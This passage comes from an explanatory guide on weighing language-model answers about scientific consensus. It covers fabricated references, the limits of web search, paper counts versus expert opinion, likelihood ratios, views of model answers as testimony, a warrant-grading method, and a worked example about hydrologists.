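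The rates by field may also understate how often models fail when they produce references from memory. Models failed on 74.1 percent of references when the prompt asked for recent work and on 55.0 percent when it asked for classic work. The overall rate of 41.7 percent is below both, so other references must have lowered it, probably those from a third set of prompts in which the models chose five papers from a supplied list.

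Repetition and agreement between models screened out most of the false references.

| Where the reference appeared | Share that the databases confirmed |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In two or three of its runs | 88.9% |

Agreement between models is a better check here than on yes-or-no questions because two models will rarely invent the same title. The supplied lists may have inflated these figures, though, since models choosing from the same list of real papers will often agree.

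The filter also favours famous work. The median confirmed reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Some references that only one model gave were real, and a specialist may need those. A confirmed reference may not support the claim attached to it, so someone still has to read it.

False references are now entering the literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and measured how far the share with no match had risen above its level before chatbots. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. The real researchers named in these references had 58.3 percent more citations than those named in comparable real references.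 If future models train on these papers, several could learn the same false reference, which would make agreement between models a weaker filter.

### What web search repairs

Web search helps when someone has written the answer down but the model can't produce it from its training. A search can confirm that a reference exists, identify who wrote an obscure paper and turn up work from after the training cutoff. It can't find what experts have only said aloud. It often reaches only the abstract of a paywalled article, and it may return a fringe paper alongside a sound one. Scholarly search engines also rank results largely by citations, so fame can influence the answer a second time.

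In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much searching the literature helps. They took 718 claims that the curators of five scientific databases had accepted or rejected, such as the claim that one protein activates another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the claims from memory, after reading the top five abstracts from a search, and as part of ProClaim, a program that searches repeatedly and records which facts support or contradict a claim. The last column shows the score for always giving the more common answer.

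| Claims about | From memory | Five abstracts | ProClaim | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | 63% | 66% | 80% | 62% |
| Signals between cells | 53% | 48% | 78% | 60% |
| Gene regulation | 21% | 60% | 72% | 61% |
| Planets around other stars | 7% | 36% | 66% | 54% |
| States of atomic nuclei | 5% | 13% | 52% | 91% |

The scores from memory in the last three rows are low partly because Ai and colleagues had removed claims that a model could answer unaided and counted "uncertain" as a miss. The first two rows are a fairer test of memory. In those rows, a simple search raised the score slightly on one set and lowered it on the other. When the abstracts didn't mention a claim, the model too often concluded that it was false. This is a particular risk with settled knowledge, because researchers seldom write papers to confirm what everyone already accepts.

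Repeated searching did much better, but it still failed on nearly half of the claims about atomic nuclei. Ai and colleagues searched scholarly databases, so searching the open web could work better or worse. A user can check a searched answer by seeing whether its sources state the claim or just don't mention it.

### A count of papers is not a count of experts

A model with access to the whole literature would still have to infer opinions from papers. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) attempted this for research on high-temperature superconductors in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* These materials carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory can't explain, and physicists have argued for decades about how they do it.

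The researchers found 179,538 papers on superconductivity and kept the most cited tenth from each year. GPT-5 mini scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine possible mechanisms. The results are based on the 5,446 papers that supported at least one. Magnetic fluctuations, crystal vibrations and strong interactions between electrons received the most support.

Cheng and colleagues didn't poll any physicists, so they can't show that these scores match physicists' views. Suppose a field has 100 members. Twenty favour one theory and write ten papers each, while the other 80 favour a rival and write one each. Then 200 of the 280 papers, or 71 percent, favour the first theory, but only 20 percent of the experts do. The papers in the study also date back to 1950, so many record opinions that their authors have since changed or can no longer defend.

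The result also depends on how the researchers weight the papers. In one version, they multiplied each score by the paper's citations and gave more weight to newer research methods. A method from 20 years ago counted 37 percent as much as a new one (e^(−0.05 × 20)). This shifted support between mechanisms and, for pure elements, moved it away from crystal vibrations, the conventional explanation. Cheng and colleagues see this as a possible sign of emerging reinterpretations. It could equally mean that physicists no longer write much about an explanation they accept. Citations can't show which interpretation is right, because the method can't tell whether a paper cites another to support it or to criticise it.

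On a sample of 50 papers, the scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt, and somewhat more when they used other OpenAI models. This shows that the scores are consistent on that sample, but not that they describe what physicists believe. Cheng and colleagues warn that complete consensus is "extremely challenging to reach, even among our own authors".

The researchers could test the method by asking these papers' living authors which mechanism they now favour for each family of materials, counting each person once, and comparing the result with the scores. Someone using a chatbot can do a smaller check by asking, in separate conversations, what share of recent papers supports a theory and what share of specialists does. If the two figures are the same and the model cites no survey, its figure for specialists is probably based on the share of papers.

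## Deciding how much weight an answer deserves

The tests in the earlier sections show how often a model is right, how much its answers vary and which errors it shares with other models. A reader still has to decide how far a particular answer should change their mind.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an answer is the probability of getting that answer if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If a model answers yes to 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, its yes has a ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. An answer with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim.

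Bayes' rule shows how to use the ratio. It works with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

A claim with a 50 percent chance of being true has odds of 1. A yes with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies those odds by 4, which gives a chance of 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. If the claim started at 10 percent, its odds were 1/9, and the same yes raises them to 4/9, a chance of about 31 percent. A surprising claim can therefore still be probably false after a fairly good model answers yes.

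### How a score of 80 percent can mislead

GPT-5 mini judged 80 percent of business hypotheses correctly but rejected only 16.4 percent of the unsupported ones. Cicek and colleagues don't report how many supported hypotheses it accepted, so the 95 percent below is only an illustration.

| Answer | If the hypothesis is supported | If it is unsupported | Likelihood ratio | A 50 percent chance becomes |
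|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | 83.6% | 1.14 | 53% |
| No | 5% | 16.4% | 0.30 | 23% |

If 81 percent of the hypotheses were supported, this model would score 0.81 × 95 + 0.19 × 16.4, or 80 percent. But a yes from it is almost no evidence that a claim is true. Someone who starts at even odds and takes "80 percent accurate" to mean that a claim is 80 percent likely to be true has used a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 1.14.

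The invented figure of 95 percent hardly affects the result for a yes. Even if the model had accepted every supported hypothesis, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.836, or 1.20, and a yes would raise an even chance to 54 percent. The result for a no is much less certain. If the model had accepted 90 percent of the supported hypotheses, a no would lower an even chance to 38 percent rather than 23.

The starting chance also matters. In a collection where 81 percent of hypotheses are supported, a yes from this model raises the chance to 83 percent and a no lowers it to 57 percent, so most of the hypotheses the model rejects would still be supported.

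A ratio applies only to one model and one kind of claim. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which users kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed such statements in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses. If each model also affirmed 95 percent of true statements, a yes would have a ratio of about 1,200 for the best model and 8 for the worst. Both are far above 1.14, probably because it is easier to recognise a false statement about a square than an unsupported hypothesis about marketing.

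An evaluator needs both true and false test claims to estimate a ratio. Suppose a model accepts 47 of 50 true claims and none of 50 false ones. It could still accept up to about 6 percent of false claims in general, so a cautious estimate of the ratio is 0.94 ÷ 0.06, or about 16, rather than infinity.

Ratios from independent answers multiply. If three independent models are each right 80 percent of the time and all say yes, their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In the earlier example, correlated errors lowered the combined ratio to about 6.

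### Evidence that the reader has already counted

Suppose a reader starts with an even chance that a claim is true, studies the published research and moves to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The reader then gets a yes from a model that is four times as likely to answer yes when a claim is true as when it is false. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if the model's answer came entirely from the same research, the reader has counted that research twice and should have stayed at 80 percent.

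*Argument Screens Off Authority* explains the logic with a wet sidewalk. If a sprinkler runs mainly at night, the sidewalk is more likely to be slippery at night. Once someone knows that the sprinkler is on, knowing the time of day doesn't help them predict whether the sidewalk is slippery, because the time affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Similarly, once a computer has checked a proof, anyone deciding whether to believe it no longer needs to consider who wrote it.

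Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticised the idea that a novice should settle a dispute between experts by counting how many are on each side. His argument relied roughly on the principle that an opinion that merely follows another adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but replies that the principle isn't true in general.

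Coady's reply matters for language models because even a follower can filter out some errors. Suppose a model repeats 95 percent of the true claims that the literature supports, but only 80 percent of the false ones. A yes from the model then has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, which raises the confidence of a reader who already knows the literature from 80 to 83 percent. The model may also have been trained on work the reader has never seen, in another language or field. The reader can ask which sources support the answer, look them up, and give extra weight only to the new ones.

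### An answer as testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean what people learn from others' statements. If a model's answer is testimony, a reader should judge it much as they would judge a colleague's answer.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) supports this view by looking at how people use chatbots. It uses a distinction between informants and mere sources from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker. A thermometer is a mere source, so we check whether it is calibrated, not whether it is honest. With an informant, we challenge claims, accept retractions and ask whether the speaker is in a position to know, as people routinely do with chatbots.

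Some scientists recommend the same attitude for practical reasons. In the debate *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), Schulz and colleagues compare models to knowledgeable research assistants, who can do excellent work but make mistakes. They conclude that science's existing rules on checking and acknowledging work are enough.

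The philosopher P.D. Magnus objects in *On trusting chatbots* that testimony requires knowledge and sincerity. When a student says they are from Vermont, he assumes that the student knows this and means it. A chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can't meet either condition. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a model doesn't weigh evidence or have anything at stake when it is wrong.

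The point about knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions. Under the one with the strictest consistency requirement, a model knows a fact only if it also accepts everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it, a test most people would fail. A more practical definition requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. For example, a model that knows Lionel Messi has changed teams should also give the right league. The tests in the section on rewording can check this.

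Before relying on an answer as testimony, a reader needs evidence that the model is competent in the subject and, as a partial substitute for sincerity, that its answer doesn't change with what the user seems to want. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which studies what models say about their own minds, adds two conditions, reference and causation, from the philosophy of testimony. In economics, for example, this means that economists' views must have helped cause an answer about what economists think. Finally, a person has to take responsibility for the answer, because the model can't.

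### An answer as a reading from an instrument

In the same debate, Bender, Bergstrom and West reject the comparison with research assistants. They argue that people can take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them, while models are tools that produce errors. The main advantage of this view is that evaluators don't have to settle whether a model has beliefs. They can estimate a likelihood ratio just by comparing the model's answers with known ones, as they would check a thermometer against known temperatures.

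Magnus doubts that this comparison works for chatbots. If a human source is right about everything we can check, it would be a coincidence for their knowledge to run out exactly where ours does. But a chatbot's competence can end abruptly. In 2023, ChatGPT explained a well-known argument about values in science quite well but was often badly wrong about a related idea, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. In one exchange, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

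That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the problem remains wherever a model is much more accurate on one part of a discipline than another. An evaluator can check for this by measuring the model's accuracy on half of a discipline's topics and seeing how well that predicts its accuracy on the other half. If the prediction is poor, each topic needs its own test.

A model can also change without warning. Schulz and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce their own results while revising a paper, probably because the supplier had altered the model. They recommend open models that researchers can run themselves. To rely on an answer as a measurement, a user therefore needs a recent test of the same version, on the same kind of question, in the same part of the discipline.

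### An answer as a summary of other people's testimony

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, whom Magnus quotes, compare language models to writing, print and libraries, all of which pass information from one group of people to another. On this view, even if a model has no knowledge of its own, its answer can be worth believing because the people who wrote its training text knew things.

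*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds that the history behind an answer supports it only if the corrections people made to their claims survived both the selection of the text and the training. The paper predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source, its exact words or the reasons to doubt it. This fits the results on references in the previous section, where models cited many real papers but got details wrong.

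Bender, Bergstrom and West make the strong objection that a model writing a literature review from memory produces a claim and then predicts which citations usually accompany similar text, rather than deriving the claim from the papers it cites. Schulz and colleagues reply that calling models mere patterns of words ignores what tuning adds, including some ability to combine ideas and criticise their own output. A system that retrieves documents before it answers avoids part of the problem, although it can still misreport them.

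The summary view also doesn't fit some answers, such as GPT-6 Astra's solutions to unpublished physics problems, which weren't in any text. But it best describes where most answers about what researchers in a discipline believe come from. A reader who takes this view has to find out whose views the text represents, whether it includes recent corrections, and whether the cited sources support the answer. The instrument view is still the best guide to measuring how often such summaries are right.

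### Grading recommendations that have no answer key

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (September 2026), Vardi and Sedoc propose a way to grade a recommendation when nobody knows the right answer. Their central idea is that a recommendation has more warrant if it remains supported in a wider range of situations. A program tests this by asking the model to choose between the same two options many times.

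Suppose the question is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

| Test | Example | Grade if the choice reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask it ten more times | No Warrant |
| Reword it | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| Narrow it | Ask about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| Widen or shift it | Ask about high-school students | Basic Warrant |

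A choice that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. The earliest failure determines the grade, so passing the later tests can't make up for failing to repeat an answer.

This is more useful than a consistency score because it separates bad reversals from reasonable ones. Suppose a model places geography closer to geology than to sociology, but reverses its choice when asked about human geography. The reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, but it shows that the reader needs to specify which branch of geography they mean.

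Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 everyday questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's choices received a grade of No Warrant on 25 questions and Llama 3.1 8B's on 81, so the grade depends heavily on the model. The grade also differs from stated confidence. Two models stated 100 percent confidence in their choice of whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet both changed their choice when the program repeated the question.

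The best evidence for the method comes from 40 other questions whose warrant experts had graded or reviewed in advance. GPT-5.6-Sol's grade matched the expected one on 60 percent of them and GPT-4.1 nano's on 30 percent. Random grading would match 25 percent. On the 30 questions where experts had a preferred option, no model that got a grade above No Warrant chose the other option. This is encouraging, but even 30 correct choices out of 30 could come from a model with an error rate of up to about 10 percent.

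The other main result is weaker. Higher grades went with more agreement among members of the public, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the models. But people can be divided about a question that has a good answer. For example, they split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, so a method that tracked public agreement perfectly would treat that question as doubtful.

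The most serious problem, which Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge, is that a "stubborn" model that always gives the same wrong answer would get Strong Warrant every time. The grade also depends on how many tests the program runs. If each of the roughly 14 repeats and rewordings had a 2 percent chance of causing a reversal for no good reason, about a quarter of sound recommendations would fail at least one.

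A low grade is therefore a good reason to distrust a recommendation, but a high grade is a weaker reason to trust it. Someone could measure how much weaker by running the same tests on questions with known answers. If 60 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones got Strong Warrant, that grade would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Until someone measures this for questions about disciplines, the tests don't justify the word "warrant".

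### Matching the weight to the use

An answer can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

A lead needs only a reasonable chance of being worth the time to check. If one suggestion in ten is useful and saves three hours, it is worth spending five minutes on each, but each one still has to be checked. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written. Claude reported that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The study had analysed poems from community workshops, hadn't looked at memory and contained no such figure.

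A model's leads can also be one-sided. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed unprompted that an effect might not exist, so a user who wants that possibility considered has to ask for it. Other models' ratings of the ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists', so asking a second model to pick the best leads is a poor substitute for asking an expert.

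A rough estimate is good enough when every value in its range leads to the same decision. Suppose several models' estimates of the share of geographers who hold a view range from 55 to 80 percent. A teacher deciding whether the view is common enough to cover in class doesn't need a more precise figure. Feeling satisfied with an answer isn't a good test of whether it is good enough. In *MonitrLLM*, a pilot by Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), students rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT at 4.19 out of 5 on average, although 23.1 percent of the conversations had failed to achieve their goal.

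A measurement in a study needs much stronger evidence. If a researcher uses a model to label many claims, the share of true claims is

(share labelled true − yes rate for false claims) ÷ (yes rate for true claims − yes rate for false claims)

The model in the worked example labels 95 percent of supported hypotheses and 83.6 percent of unsupported ones true. It would therefore label between 83.6 and 95 percent of any large collection true. A one-point error in that share changes the estimated share of supported hypotheses by almost nine points. With 1,000 hypotheses, sampling error alone would be about 16 points either way. A researcher should therefore have people label a random sample, measure both rates in each group being compared, and use a model version that won't change during the study.

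A claim about what experts think needs a survey. A model can help find one. If nobody has run one, the model's estimate may be useful, but the writer should present it as a model's estimate.

### What a report should disclose

In the debate about language models in science, Marelli and colleagues ask authors to state which models they used and how, and to publish the prompts and responses where possible. For questions about a discipline, a full report would include:

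1. the exact question, the permitted answers, and whether it asks for a fact, experts' opinions or a judgment
2. the reference answer with its source and date, or a statement that none exists
3. each model's version and supplier, the dates and settings, and whether it could search the web
4. every wording and response, with any stored instructions
5. the number of runs, the unusable answers and any reruns
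6. the rules for combining answers, and when the evaluator chose them
7. the split of answers for each wording and model
8. the results on similar questions with known answers, separately for true and false claims
9. the starting probability, the final one, and any evidence that both the reader and the models may have used
10. who checked the result and takes responsibility for it

### One question from start to finish

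Suppose a journalist wants to know whether most hydrologists, who study the movement of water on land, think their field relies too heavily on computer simulations. All the details and figures in this example are invented.

The journalist uses a chatbot with web search to look for a survey, but it finds only two essays by hydrologists who distrust simulations. The question is about experts' opinions, and the report will have to say there is no reference answer.

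The journalist then writes the claim as "More than half of hydrologists think that hydrology relies too heavily on computer simulations" and allows the answers yes, no and unsure. Three models from different companies will answer from memory. Each will be given four wordings of the claim, one of them an exact negation, five times each, for a total of 20 answers per model. The journalist decides in advance that a model's verdict is yes if at least 15 of its 20 answers support the claim, and that the group's verdict is yes only if all three models have a verdict of yes.

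Of the 60 answers, 52 support the claim (19, 17 and 16 from the three models), so the group's verdict is yes. Six of the other eight are no or unsure, and two are refusals. The journalist reports the refusals and doesn't ask those questions again.

To find out how much weight this verdict deserves, the journalist puts 80 similar claims through the same procedure, all from surveys of earth scientists published after the models' training cutoffs. The group's verdict is yes for 28 of the 40 true claims and 12 of the 40 false ones, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. With so few claims, the real ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.9.

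Before reading the essays, the journalist thought the claim was as likely to be true as false. The essays made it seem more likely, but the models may have learned from them too. To avoid counting the essays twice, the journalist starts from the original 50 percent. The verdict raises this to 70 percent, with a range of 58 to 80 percent.

The journalist reports finding no survey of hydrologists, and writes that three language models answered that most hydrologists would agree, but that 12 of the models' 40 yes answers to similar questions were wrong. The journalist signs the article and puts the model versions, dates, prompts, all the responses and the test results in an online file.

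An editor wants the headline "Most hydrologists distrust computer simulations". Running the language model more times wouldn't justify it, so the journalist asks 40 randomly chosen hydrologists whether their field relies too heavily on simulations. All of them reply, and 30 say yes, which is 75 percent with a margin of error of about 13 points. The journalist can now write that most hydrologists think their field relies too heavily on simulations. The headline still has to change, because someone can think a field overuses simulations without distrusting them.
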